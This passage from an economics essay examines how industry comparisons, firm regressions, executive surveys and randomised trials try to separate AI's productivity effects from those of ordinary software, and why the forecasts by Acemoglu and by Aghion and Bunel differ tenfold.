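This could still be an effect of AI. If some national problem would otherwise have slowed every industry equally, AI may have protected the industries that used it. But the comparison group includes restaurants, hotels, airlines and construction, and 2022 and 2023 were probably unusual years for many of them. Their output growth rose from 1.0 to 3.0 percent a year on average, while labour's contribution to it rose from 0.07 to 0.94 percentage points. That looks like businesses hiring again after the pandemic.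 If they hired staff faster than customers returned, their productivity growth would have fallen for reasons that barely affected software publishers.

The same problem affects the paper's finding that AI saves on labour and other inputs. Labour's contribution to output growth rose slightly in AI-intensive industries, from 0.74 to 0.86 points. Highfill and Samuels estimate a saving of 0.76 points only because it rose much more in other industries.

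The small share of firms using AI raises further doubt about an effect this large. A sector could reach the top quarter with an adoption rate of only about 7 percent. If firms using AI produced 7 percent of a sector's output, they would have needed TFP gains of about 30 percent a year to add 2.1 points to its growth. However, Highfill and Samuels measured adoption by counting firms, and as with the national figures, weighting by size would reduce the required gains, perhaps by a lot.

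BEA added data for 2024 in an April 2026 update. Nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole in 2021–24. This is unsurprising, since AI-intensive industries already had faster TFP growth on average before 2022. BEA does not claim that AI caused the difference, and it warns that real estate's TFP may reflect mismatched price measures. Statisticians use rents to price the output of owner-occupied housing, but they use a different method to price the buildings as an input.

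### Prices as a second test

If AI lets businesses produce more cheaply, competition should push them to charge less. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) tested this with the same industries and years. In that study, prices in AI-intensive industries rose 2.3 percentage points a year less than predicted from the comparison group. With the earlier AI survey, the estimate was 2.4 points.

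This seems to strengthen the productivity result, but the two aren't independent. The researchers take prices and TFP from the same accounts, which link them by definition:

**output price growth = contribution of input prices − TFP growth**

The price gap is about the same size with either AI survey, but its source differs. In the main estimate, TFP accounts for 2.1 of the 2.3 points, so the price gap is largely the TFP gap measured again. With the earlier survey, TFP accounts for only 0.9 of the 2.4 points, and slower growth in labour costs accounts for the other 1.5.

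This estimate also depends largely on the comparison group. Its prices rose by 5.6 percent a year in 2022–23, when inflation was high nationwide, up from 2.2 percent before. Price growth in AI-intensive industries also increased, from 1.2 to 2.3 percent a year. Highfill and Samuels state that their results don't show causation. They suggest, for example, that AI might be so expensive that firms temporarily hold down pay to afford it.

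### What businesses meant by AI

All of these estimates depend on businesses' own reports of whether they use AI, and the Census Bureau has asked about it in several ways:

| Survey | Period covered | Answers offered | Used AI | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Annual Business Survey | 2016–18 | Did not use; tested; low, moderate or high use; don't know | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 2022 Annual Business Survey | 2021 | Not at all; a little; somewhat; a lot | 4.8% | Not offered |
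| 2023 Annual Business Survey | 2020–22 | Not applicable; applicable but not used; tested; used; don't know | 5.2% | 24.6% |
| 2023 Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Previous two weeks | Yes; no; don't know | 4.4% | 14.4% |

Highfill and Samuels counted testing AI as use, and "don't know" as no use. The apparent fall in AI use from 5.2 to 4.4 percent may come entirely from the switch to a question about the previous two weeks. The "don't know" answers could matter more, because if only a fifth of the businesses that gave this answer in the 2023 Annual Business Survey were using AI, the true rate would have been about 10 percent instead of 5.

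The Census Bureau's definitions of AI also varied. In the 2019 and 2023 editions of the Annual Business Survey, it described AI as technology that makes machines intelligent, with examples such as website recommendations and demand forecasts. In the 2022 edition, it gave only a few examples, including machine learning, planning and decision-making. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, it described AI as systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and listed "data analytics" and "decision making systems" among the applications.

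Ordinary software can do some of those things. A business that analyses its sales with fixed formulas could reasonably have answered yes, and one whose payment software includes a machine-learning fraud detector might have answered no because it didn't know about the model. The survey data that economists use to compare industries therefore already mix AI with ordinary software.

TechInformed reports that the Census Bureau changed the wording again in November 2025. This complicates comparisons with later years. TechInformed also summarises a BEA paper from July 2026 that checked businesses' predictions of their own AI use. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Their predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a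 quarter in six months but it grew by 14 percent.

Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries. If businesses that wanted to automate work were succeeding, for example, their industries should have needed less labour. The paper found some links, including one with more intensive use of R&D, but BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that there was often no clear connection. Industry data may be too coarse to show one, since a few successful adopters can barely affect the average of a sector where most firms don't use AI.

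### Makers and users

The AI-intensive group includes publishing, data processing and computer systems design, which contain many of the companies that make AI and ordinary software. Fast productivity growth in these industries could come from improvements in their own products rather than from AI helping the businesses that use it.

Stiroh dealt with this problem in his study of computers, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), by separating industries that made information technology from those that used it. He found gains in both. In the 2001 version, he reported that productivity rose significantly more in the industries that used the technology most intensively than in others. His summary for the New York Fed adds that most industries improved after 1995, so the revival was not confined to computer makers.

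Highfill and Samuels decided that they could not yet separate makers from users in the same way for AI. A computer factory mainly makes computers, but the companies that build the leading AI models often sell many other products, and some sold them long before AI. So they kept makers and users together, which assumes that using AI has a larger effect than making it in industries that do both.

Suppose, for example, that TFP grew by 5 percent a year in the three software industries and by 0.9 percent in the other eight AI-intensive industries. The average for all eleven would be 2.0 percent, about what Highfill and Samuels found. Yet TFP in the eight industries that mainly use AI would have grown only slightly faster than the average for all eleven before 2022.

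AI and computers also show different patterns across the two productivity measures. In *Are ICT Spillovers Driving the New Economy?*, Stiroh (2002) found that manufacturing industries with more information and communications technology had larger gains in labour productivity but not in TFP. Growth accounting predicts this result when businesses buy useful equipment and statisticians record it as capital. For AI, Highfill and Samuels found a larger effect on TFP than on labour productivity. Unrecorded AI could explain this, because the benefits of free or bundled tools are counted in TFP. The post-pandemic slowdown in the comparison group could also explain it.

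Early industry results can also change as more years of data arrive. Basu and Fernald later studied TFP from 1987 to 2004 in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology* and found that the 1990s acceleration had spread well beyond the technology's makers. Highfill and Samuels had only two years of data after their starting date for AI.

### Growth rates and changes in growth

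Comparisons with more recent data give weaker results. Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national labour productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the sector's AI adoption in 2025, weighted by firms' employment. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked.

Sectors with more AI had larger increases in productivity growth on average, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with low reported adoption and a large increase. When Syverson left retail out, the correlation more than doubled and was much less likely to be due to chance. He warns that this puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice", and he is right to be cautious, because retail is a large sector and whatever raised its productivity may also have raised productivity in sectors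 that use more AI. Retailers may also use more predictive AI than they report, because it is built into the software that manages their stock and prices.

Çakır Melek and Miller found that industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points a year faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. Adoption explained 19 percent of the variation between industries. When they instead compared adoption with the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth since 2010–19, it explained only 3 percent.

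The second comparison is more informative about AI. In the BEA data, labour productivity in AI-intensive industries was already growing by 2.9 percent a year before 2022, compared with 1.2 percent elsewhere. An economist would therefore find faster growth in industries with more AI even if AI had no effect. Çakır Melek and Miller's second comparison also has a weakness, because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its productivity. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less AI use.

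Gains were also concentrated in a small part of the economy. When Çakır Melek and Miller added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest, the total stayed below zero until they had included about 64 percent of the economy. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most, as they had before the pandemic. The researchers point out that a new technology can produce this pattern while it is still spreading. But if these sectors' lead predates generative AI, it is not by itself a sign of AI.

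### Industries that already relied on software

The main weakness of comparing industries to separate AI from ordinary software is that the same industries use a lot of both. Before 2022, software added 0.29 percentage points a year to output growth in the industries that Highfill and Samuels call AI-intensive, and 0.06 points in the others. Computers and communications equipment added 0.38 points in the first group and 0.06 in the second. Ranking industries by their overall use of information technology might have produced much the same groups.

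Difference-in-differences accounts for each industry's usual growth rate, so it removes a steady advantage from software but not a change in that advantage. Suppose the pandemic pushed businesses to move their records and meetings online, and the benefits appeared after 2021. Industries that already relied on software would probably gain most. The year effect would remove only the part of the gain that all industries shared, and the estimate would include the rest as an effect of AI. Conversely, if ordinary software was running out of easy improvements, growth in these industries would have slowed without AI, and the method would understate AI's effect.

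An economist could address this by including both technologies in the same equation:

**growth in an industry = industry effect + year effect + β × AI use after 2021 + δ × software use after 2021 + error**

Here β would measure the extra growth in industries with more AI, compared with others that rely equally on software. The studies by BEA, Syverson and the Kansas City Fed don't include software use this way. Highfill and Samuels estimate whether software's own contribution rose more in AI-intensive industries after 2021, and find a difference of only 0.05 points, well within the margin of error. This result suggests that these industries didn't suddenly add much more software than others, but it can't show whether they got more out of the software they had.

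The combined equation would be hard to estimate well. Software statistics include AI, so δ would pick up part of AI's effect unless the economist measured software use in an earlier period, such as 2010. Separating the two effects also requires industries that rely heavily on software but use little AI, or the reverse. Data on AI adoption are available for only 19 sectors, which may include too few such industries.

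## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that use other software

Some firms use AI while others in the same industry, with otherwise similar software, don't. Economists can compare these firms using data on individual firms, but not using data on national totals or broad sectors. For example, they can take two insurers of the same size that both use cloud computing and a customer database, and check whether the one that also uses AI produces more per worker. If it does, the cloud computing and the database are unlikely to be the reason.

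Economists make thousands of these comparisons at once with a regression, an equation that estimates how productivity differs with each characteristic of a firm when the others stay the same:

**log(productivity) = constant + β × AI use + γ × other digital tools + δ × skills + size effect + industry effect + error**

AI use is 1 for firms that use AI and 0 for the rest. Because productivity is in logarithms, a β of 0.10 means AI users are about 10 percent more productive than non-users with the same tools, skills, size and industry.

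If the economist leaves out the other digital tools, β has a different meaning. It now compares AI users with all other firms of the same size, skills and industry, whatever software they have. The two versions of β are linked by a simple rule:

**β without other tools = β with other tools + (γ × extra tools that AI users have)**

Suppose each digital tool other than AI raises productivity by 4 percent, and firms that use AI have three more of these tools than similar firms that don't. Even if AI has no effect, the AI users will be about 12 percent more productive, and a regression that leaves out the other tools will show the whole difference as an effect of AI.

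### Productive firms adopt AI first

Firms choose whether to use AI, and those that choose it often already differed from those that don't. Economists call this problem *selection*. A well-run company with good data and skilled staff may adopt AI early, but it would probably have been more productive even without AI.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that UK firms with higher labour productivity, higher pay and more employees were more likely to use AI, even within the same industry. AI probably explains little of the productivity difference, because 89 percent of the UK executives surveyed said it had not changed productivity at their firms. *Who Adopts AI?* (2026) reports that firm size and digital infrastructure predict adoption in Denmark. Scientific and technical graduates are more common at firms that use core AI technologies, while other graduates are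 more common at firms that use generative AI. The right controls for skills may therefore differ between predictive and generative AI.

### What happens when other tools enter the equation

The most extensive comparisons come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Firm-level survey answers are confidential, so OECD researchers write one statistical program and experts in each country run it on their own data. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023) did this for 11 countries in *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*. AI users, especially large ones, tended to be more productive than other firms. But skills, fast internet and other digital technologies seemed to be critical to that advantage.

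Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, extended the work to 15 countries, with surveys from 2017 to 2023. In 14 of them, they compared the productivity of AI users and non-users, measured as turnover per worker. The table gives the AI users' advantage in percent, first among firms of similar size, age and industry, and then with further controls. "Tools" means the share of other digital technologies that a firm uses. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

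| Country | AI users' advantage | With further controls | Controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 31* | 20* | Tools |
| Portugal | 20* | 7 | Tools |
| Canada | 18* | 6 | Tools, skills, broadband |
| South Korea | 18* | 2 | Tools |
| Estonia | 17* | 6 | Tools, skills, broadband |
| Netherlands | 17* | 1 | Tools, skills, broadband |
| Italy | 16* | 7* | Tools |
| Denmark | 12* | 2 | Tools, skills |
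| Japan | 11 | −7 | Tools |
| Germany | 8* | 3 | Skills, exports |
| France | 8* | 0 | Tools |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 2 | Tools |
| Israel | 7 | −3 | Skills, broadband |
| Switzerland | 4 | −2 | Tools, skills |

(The percentages are the regression coefficients multiplied by 100, which slightly understates the larger gaps. Belgium's 31 is exactly 36 percent.)

AI users had a significant advantage in ten countries before the further controls, but only in Belgium and Italy afterwards. The simple average advantage across all 14 countries fell from about 14 percent to 3 percent. Most of the apparent AI advantage therefore reflects that AI users were more digital or more skilled in general.

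South Korea illustrates the rule above because the only control added there was the share of other tools a firm used. Adding it cut the AI coefficient from 17.6 to 1.6 percent, so the other tools account for almost the whole productivity gap between AI users and similar firms. A firm with all the other tools was about 52.5 percent more productive than one with none. The rule therefore implies that AI users had about 30 percentage points more of the other tools than similar firms, since 0.30 × 52.5 is about 16, the size of the drop.

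AI may still have had an effect even where the result lost statistical significance. In the Netherlands, the 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining advantage runs from about −3 to 6 percent, which rules out anything close to the original 17 percent. In Portugal, it runs from about −4 to 18 percent, so a large effect is still possible. The Danish result is harder to interpret because the sample shrank from 15,598 observations to 4,001 when the researchers added controls that some surveys hadn't covered. Part of the fall in the estimated advantage may therefore come from comparing different firms.

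Turnover per worker is also an imperfect measure of productivity because it counts the goods and services a firm buys as if the firm had produced them. A company that outsources much of its work therefore looks more productive. In the three countries where Calvino and colleagues could use value added instead, the advantages of firms with advanced technologies tended to be smaller.

Firms that analyse big data, meaning very large or fast-changing datasets, were still significantly more productive in Germany, South Korea, Belgium and the Netherlands after the same kind of controls. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) attributes the advantage of AI users mostly to selection, but French firms that develop their own AI were an exception and kept an advantage after the controls. These results largely predate generative AI.

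### When controls remove too much

Holding other tools constant can also leave out part of AI's effect. Suppose a company adopts AI, which directly raises its output per worker by 4 percent. To run the AI, it moves its records to the cloud, which adds another 3 percent. Without AI, the company would have had neither gain, so AI's full contribution is 7 percent. A regression that compares the company with other cloud users would give an estimate of only 4 percent. But if the company would have moved to the cloud anyway, 4 percent is correct.

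An economist can't tell these cases apart using a survey taken at one moment, because both companies report using AI and the cloud. The economist needs to know which technology each firm adopted first, and can then control for only the tools it had before AI. The OECD researchers find that advanced technologies tend to build on cloud computing, business management software and fast internet. This suggests that firms often adopt these other tools before AI, in which case controlling for them would be mostly appropriate. But firms that use two technologies together may have adopted them in either order.

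Calvino and colleagues describe a forthcoming study by the economist Frederic Warzynski, who followed Danish firms from 2017 to 2021. AI adopters increased their share of technical specialists both before and after adopting AI. The earlier increase is a sign that firms already adding specialists were more likely to adopt AI, though the later increase may be a result of adoption. Over two years, value added per worker grew 3.7 percent more at early adopters than at other firms. In a separate calculation that accounted for capital, technical staff and other staff, AI was associated with about 3 percent more value added. Comparing growth removes any permanent advantage the adopters had, but neither calculation, as described, includes a separate measure of ordinary software.

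Estimates are also wrong when firms don't report AI built into other software. If a retailer reports using a customer database but not the AI inside it, the regression's estimate of the database's benefit includes the AI's benefit.

The controls may also capture differences between firms other than their software. Schivardi (2026), discussing the OECD study, asks why some firms adopted the earlier tools. If they did so because they were better managed, the coefficient on digital tools partly measures management, and giving the same tools to a badly run firm might not help it. In the OECD study's UK data, firms where more than 80 percent of managers had a recognised management qualification were 50 percent more productive than firms where none did, a much bigger gap than the one between AI users and non-users.

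### Looking for an outside cause

Controls can only account for measured differences between firms. To get around this, economists look for an *instrument*, something that changes whether a firm uses AI but doesn't affect its productivity in any other way. A lottery for free AI licences would be close to ideal, and the randomised trials of AI tools work on the same principle. Outside an experiment, economists might use a regional subsidy or a firm's distance from AI suppliers.

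In the simplest case, the calculation is:

**effect of AI = productivity gap between firms with and without the instrument ÷ gap in their rates of AI use**

Suppose firms in regions with an AI subsidy are 1 percent more productive than firms elsewhere and 20 percentage points more likely to use AI. The estimated effect of AI is then 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 percent. Now suppose the subsidy also covers cloud software, which accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the productivity gap. AI accounts for the other 0.4, so its true effect is 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 percent. Dividing by 0.20 turns an error of 0.6 percentage points in the productivity gap into an error of 3 percentage points in the estimate.

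The main danger in using an instrument to separate AI from other software is that it may affect the use of both. Firms in places with fast internet and many technology suppliers can adopt either more easily. Universities that train AI specialists also train ordinary programmers, so a company that recruits from them gains access to both kinds of skill. To isolate the effect of AI, economists need an instrument that changes AI use without changing the use of other software, or they have to account for the other software.

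Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) measured companies' AI investment by the AI-skilled staff they employ. This has an advantage over asking whether a firm uses AI, because a machine-learning specialist does a different job from most programmers. But it can miss companies that rent AI and hire no specialists. Yotzov and colleagues summarise the main finding as a link between AI investment and both product innovation and higher company value. Neither is the same as productivity. A new product can raise a company's value partly by taking customers from rivals, which adds less to the economy than to the company.

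### A European estimate

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, set out to measure AI's causal effect on productivity in the European Union. They used data for 2019 to 2024 from the European Investment Bank's annual survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms.

For each EU firm, the researchers found the five most similar US firms of the same sector and size. They judged similarity by investment per employee, whether the firm had issued bonds or shares, whether it had introduced something new, and whether it had a formal system for monitoring its performance. If most of the five US firms used AI, they classed the EU firm as a predicted adopter. They then compared predicted adopters with other firms in the same country, sector and year, allowing for age, size and finances. They reasoned that US firms' decisions about AI don't depend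 on European policies or on anything peculiar to the EU firm.

| | AI users' advantage in turnover per worker |
|---|---|
| Actual AI use, without financial controls | 16.2% |
| Actual AI use, with financial controls | 2.8% |
| Predicted AI use, without financial controls | 15.6% |
| Predicted AI use, with financial controls | 4.1% |

The last row shows the main result, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 8 percent, based on the researchers' margin of error. The estimate was 7.9 percent for large firms and 4.0 percent for medium-sized ones. The estimates for smaller firms were negative but not significantly different from zero. Predicted adopters did not have significantly fewer employees.

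The study has a serious weakness as a measure of AI's causal effect on productivity. Among firms of the same size in the same country, sector and year, the prediction depends mainly on the four characteristics used for matching. Each of these could raise productivity without AI, and the main regression doesn't hold them constant. An innovative company with a good monitoring system is likely to resemble US firms that use AI, but it is also likely to be productive for other reasons. Using American firms to make the prediction may remove the influence of European policy, but not that of good management.

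The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret. The formula above divides the productivity gap by the difference in actual AI use, but the researchers only replaced actual use with predicted use. If predicted adopters were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms, a 4 percent productivity gap would imply that AI raised productivity by 20 percent. An effect that large would suggest that the prediction also reflected other advantages those firms had.

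The main regression controls for asset growth, profitability, debt and total assets, but not for other software. In a further test, Aldasoro and colleagues added each firm's investment in software, data, IT networks and websites. For every extra percentage point of total assets that a firm invested in these, the estimated AI effect rose by 2.4 percentage points. For a firm that invested nothing in them, the estimated effect was 3.0 percent and not statistically significant. This suggests that AI and other software work better together, but the software category includes AI software, so the test can't fully separate them.

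The survey question also combines AI with other software. Businesses were asked how far they use "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", and the definition includes algorithms and robotic process automation, which often means software that follows fixed steps. In the OECD study, firms using big data analysis kept their advantage after the controls in more countries than firms using AI did. Some of the 4 percent could therefore come from data analysis without AI.

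In *Artificial intelligence adoption*, a Bank of Italy study, Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues found no significant short-run effects of AI adoption on Italian firms, although Italy is one of the two countries where AI users kept an advantage in the OECD comparison.

### Scoring exposure to AI and software separately

The economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, and scored each occupation's exposure to AI and to software separately. A job has a high AI score if many AI patents describe tasks like its own. This approach doesn't require asking firms what they use.

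An economist could combine these scores with data on each firm's workforce to measure the firm's exposure to AI and to software, then put both measures into one regression. The AI coefficient would then reflect differences between firms whose staff are equally exposed to software but differently exposed to AI. Industry comparisons lack this separation. The scores also don't depend on whether a manager knows that a product contains AI. As with industries, the method works only if exposure to AI and exposure to software differ enough.

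However, firms can be exposed to a technology without using it. Schivardi makes this objection to a more recent study by Ekaterina Prytkova and colleagues, who used patents to score European regions' exposure to many digital technologies. They found that employment rose more where exposure was higher. Schivardi points out that the exposed activities may have been growing worldwide, whether or not local firms adopted the technologies. He also notes that Webb assumes AI will replace the work its patents resemble, whereas Prytkova and colleagues leave open whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. Webb's measures date from 2019, so they don't reflect what generative AI can do.

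### What executives report

The most direct method is to ask executives. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years and how executives expected it to affect them over the next three. Executives could choose no effect or a small or large increase or decrease, with 5 percent separating small from large.

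On average, 69 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent of all firms reported no effect on productivity. Even if every firm that reported an effect used AI, at least 84 percent of AI users reported none.

| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reporting no effect | 89% | 60% |
| Average effect on productivity, all four countries | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| United States | +0.2 to 0.3% | +2.3% |
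| United Kingdom | +0.2 to 0.3% | +1.9% |
| Germany | +0.2 to 0.3% | +0.9% |
| Australia | +0.5% | +0.9% |

In the United States, AI's past effect is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while national productivity growth picked up by about 0.7 points in Syverson's figures. The expected effect is about 0.75 points a year, roughly as large as the whole pickup. If the executives are right, AI has accounted for little of US productivity growth so far but could soon account for much more.

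The averages depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. They counted every small change as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent. The 12 percent of firms that expect a large gain therefore account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4 percent gain expected overall. If their gains averaged 15 percent instead, the overall figure would be about 2.3 percent.

Executives' estimates are much lower than those from comparing firms. Dividing the average past gain of 0.29 percent by the 69 percent of firms that use AI gives about 0.4 percent per firm using AI, a tenth of the European estimate. The two aren't directly comparable, because executives described only the last three years and the European study also covers firms that adopted AI earlier. Still, the gap fits the view that estimates from comparing firms include advantages that AI users already had.

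*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 734 executives, gives a somewhat more positive picture. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow", with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. An earlier version reports productivity gains, mainly from new products and higher demand. The gains were largest in finance and highly skilled services, and executives expected them to grow in 2026.

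Most of these adopters rent their AI, the researchers explain in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, so the gains appear mostly in TFP rather than capital deepening. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the European gains to capital deepening because employment didn't fall, but that doesn't show that firms had more capital per worker. Their main regression holds total assets constant, so extra recorded capital is unlikely to explain the 4 percent gain.

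Baslandze and colleagues measure TFP using revenue, which is a problem for studying national growth. If AI-written advertising helps one shop take $1 million of sales from another, the first shop's revenue per worker rises, but the country produces nothing extra.

Executives probably cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other software. Yotzov and colleagues gave them a list of AI technologies that included text generation and machine learning, but also robotics, and many industrial robots follow written rules. Executives also had to guess what sales per employee would have been without AI. In the past, when one UK firm forecast sales growth 10 points higher than another's, its actual growth was about 5 points higher on average. This shows that executives can predict their total sales, but not that they can tell how much of the change came from AI. US employees who answered the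 same questions expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9 percent over three years, less than half of what US executives expected.

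## From experiments on tasks to economy-wide estimates

Randomised trials don't require executives to guess what their sales would have been without AI, or economists to find companies that differ in little except their use of AI. Researchers randomly split workers into two groups, leave everyone's existing software in place and give one group an AI tool as well. If the groups are large, they start out with about the same skills, experience and software, so none of these can explain a later difference in their work.

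Trials cover only particular tasks. To get a figure for the whole economy, forecasters multiply the gains by estimates of how much work AI could help with, and those estimates again mix the effects of AI with those of ordinary software.

### Holding other software constant

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer service agents, while 3,045 others worked without it. All answered questions about orders by text chat and had been in the job for less than a year. Both groups had the same standard tools: a panel with the customer's order history and a searchable library of prepared replies. The assistant, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen language models, added a box that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could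 send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the researchers estimated two effects. They estimated the effect of access by comparing all agents who had the assistant with all those who didn't. They then scaled this up to estimate the effect of use, meaning what would happen if agents used the assistant in every chat, with random assignment as the instrument.

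| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 points | +0.18 points |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Agents with low earlier ratings gained the most. Ratings fell for the best-rated fifth of agents, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, because they spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

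Both groups also kept the same chatbot, which dealt with customers first, and the same program for matching customers to agents. If either system contained predictive AI, the trial measures what generative AI adds to it. But the trial can't separate the effect of the language model from that of the ordinary code around it. Some of the time saved may come from sending a reply with one click instead of typing it, and a program that suggests scripted replies could also save that time. Isolating the model's effect would require a third group that used such a program.

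### The study behind the forecasts

The best-known forecasts rely on another study of similar work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which first came out as a draft in 2023. It followed 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses about a large company's software. The AI assistant in the study suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and its developer had trained it further on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents.

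The company introduced the assistant through a staggered rollout, not a randomised trial, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents got it at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited. Managers chose who went first. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it at the time.

Managers' choices about which agents got the assistant mattered, because agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. When the researchers controlled only for date and location, the assistant appeared to raise output by 24 percent. When they also controlled for lasting differences between agents and for experience, the gain was 0.30 issues an hour, or 15 percent.

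Most of this gain came from speed. Chats became about 9 percent shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction didn't change. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more issues an hour. The most skilled gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The assistant shortened chats by more than Alibaba's did, perhaps because these chats involved harder problems and lasted about 40 minutes, compared with 8 at Alibaba.

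The company had first run a randomized pilot, which gave similar results but adds little evidence because it involved only about 50 agents and the researchers had no data on its control group. They instead compared the treated agents with everyone else who lacked the assistant. A different check, based on when each agent's company, office and team first got access, raised the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 issues an hour. So managers' choices probably didn't inflate the main result, but its exact size is uncertain.

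Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at periods when the assistant was out of service. Agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before they started using it, which suggests that they had learned from it. The assistant caused this gain, but statisticians who look for AI in software spending would miss it because it lies in workers' skills.

### From one task to the whole economy

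A 15 percent gain in customer support adds little to national output if customer support is a small part of the economy. Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten, provides the right weight. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy's TFP rises by the percentage fall in the task's cost multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For many tasks, the gains add up:

**TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's cost as a share of GDP × percentage fall in its cost)**

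If a country spends 2 percent of its GDP on customer support and AI cuts that cost by 10 percent, resources worth 0.2 percent of GDP become available to produce something else.

Researchers have run trials on only a few of the tasks people do at work, so forecasters use averages:

**TFP gain per year ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving ÷ number of years**

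A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up considerably. It is worth automating if the saving exceeds the cost of the AI.

Bontadini and colleagues give a simplified version of a calculation by economists at the OECD. In it, AI could help with 30 percent of tasks, businesses would find it profitable to use in 20 percent of those, and it would cut the cost of the tasks where they used it by 30 percent. The total gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent. Over ten years, that is 0.18 percentage points a year.

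The OECD economists' own estimates are higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, calculated gains separately for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year. The Japanese blog himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, reprints an abstract of related work by the same economists that gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points. In the simplified version, a third of exposed tasks would have to be worth automating to give 0.3 points, and all of them to give 0.9.

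### Why two forecasts differ tenfold

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) and *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), both first written in 2024, use the same formula to forecast how much AI will add to productivity growth over the following ten years. Acemoglu's inputs give 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's give 0.68. Both forecasts include a fourth input, labour's share of the cost of a task, because the underlying studies measure savings in workers' time, not in buildings or machines.

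The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page comparing such forecasts. The last column shows each input's share of the tenfold gap, calculated with logarithms so that the shares add up.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
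| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| **TFP gain, points a year** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **About 10** | **100%** |

Almost half of the gap comes from exposure. Acemoglu's figure is based on ratings of individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel chose an estimate that is based on the abilities jobs require and classes far more work as exposed. That estimate measures a share of tasks, which they assume is about the same as the share of GDP.

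Both forecasts base the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, rather than on evidence from language models. The study found that US firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the visual tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu used that figure, but Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would keep falling by 22 percent a year, which would raise the share to about half within ten years.

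The cost savings come from studies like the two on customer support. Acemoglu averaged a 14 percent gain from an early version of the customer-support study with a 40 percent gain from an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used 25 percent for customer support, roughly the gain agents reached after a few months, and added a 56 percent gain from a coding trial. Treating these gains as cost savings slightly overstates the savings, since resolving 14 percent more issues an hour reduces the time per issue by only 12 percent.

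These experiments provide the best evidence for separating AI from other software, but the effects they measure account for only about a sixth of the disagreement between the two forecasts. Even after perfect trials of customer support, writing and coding, one forecast would still be about seven times as large as the other.
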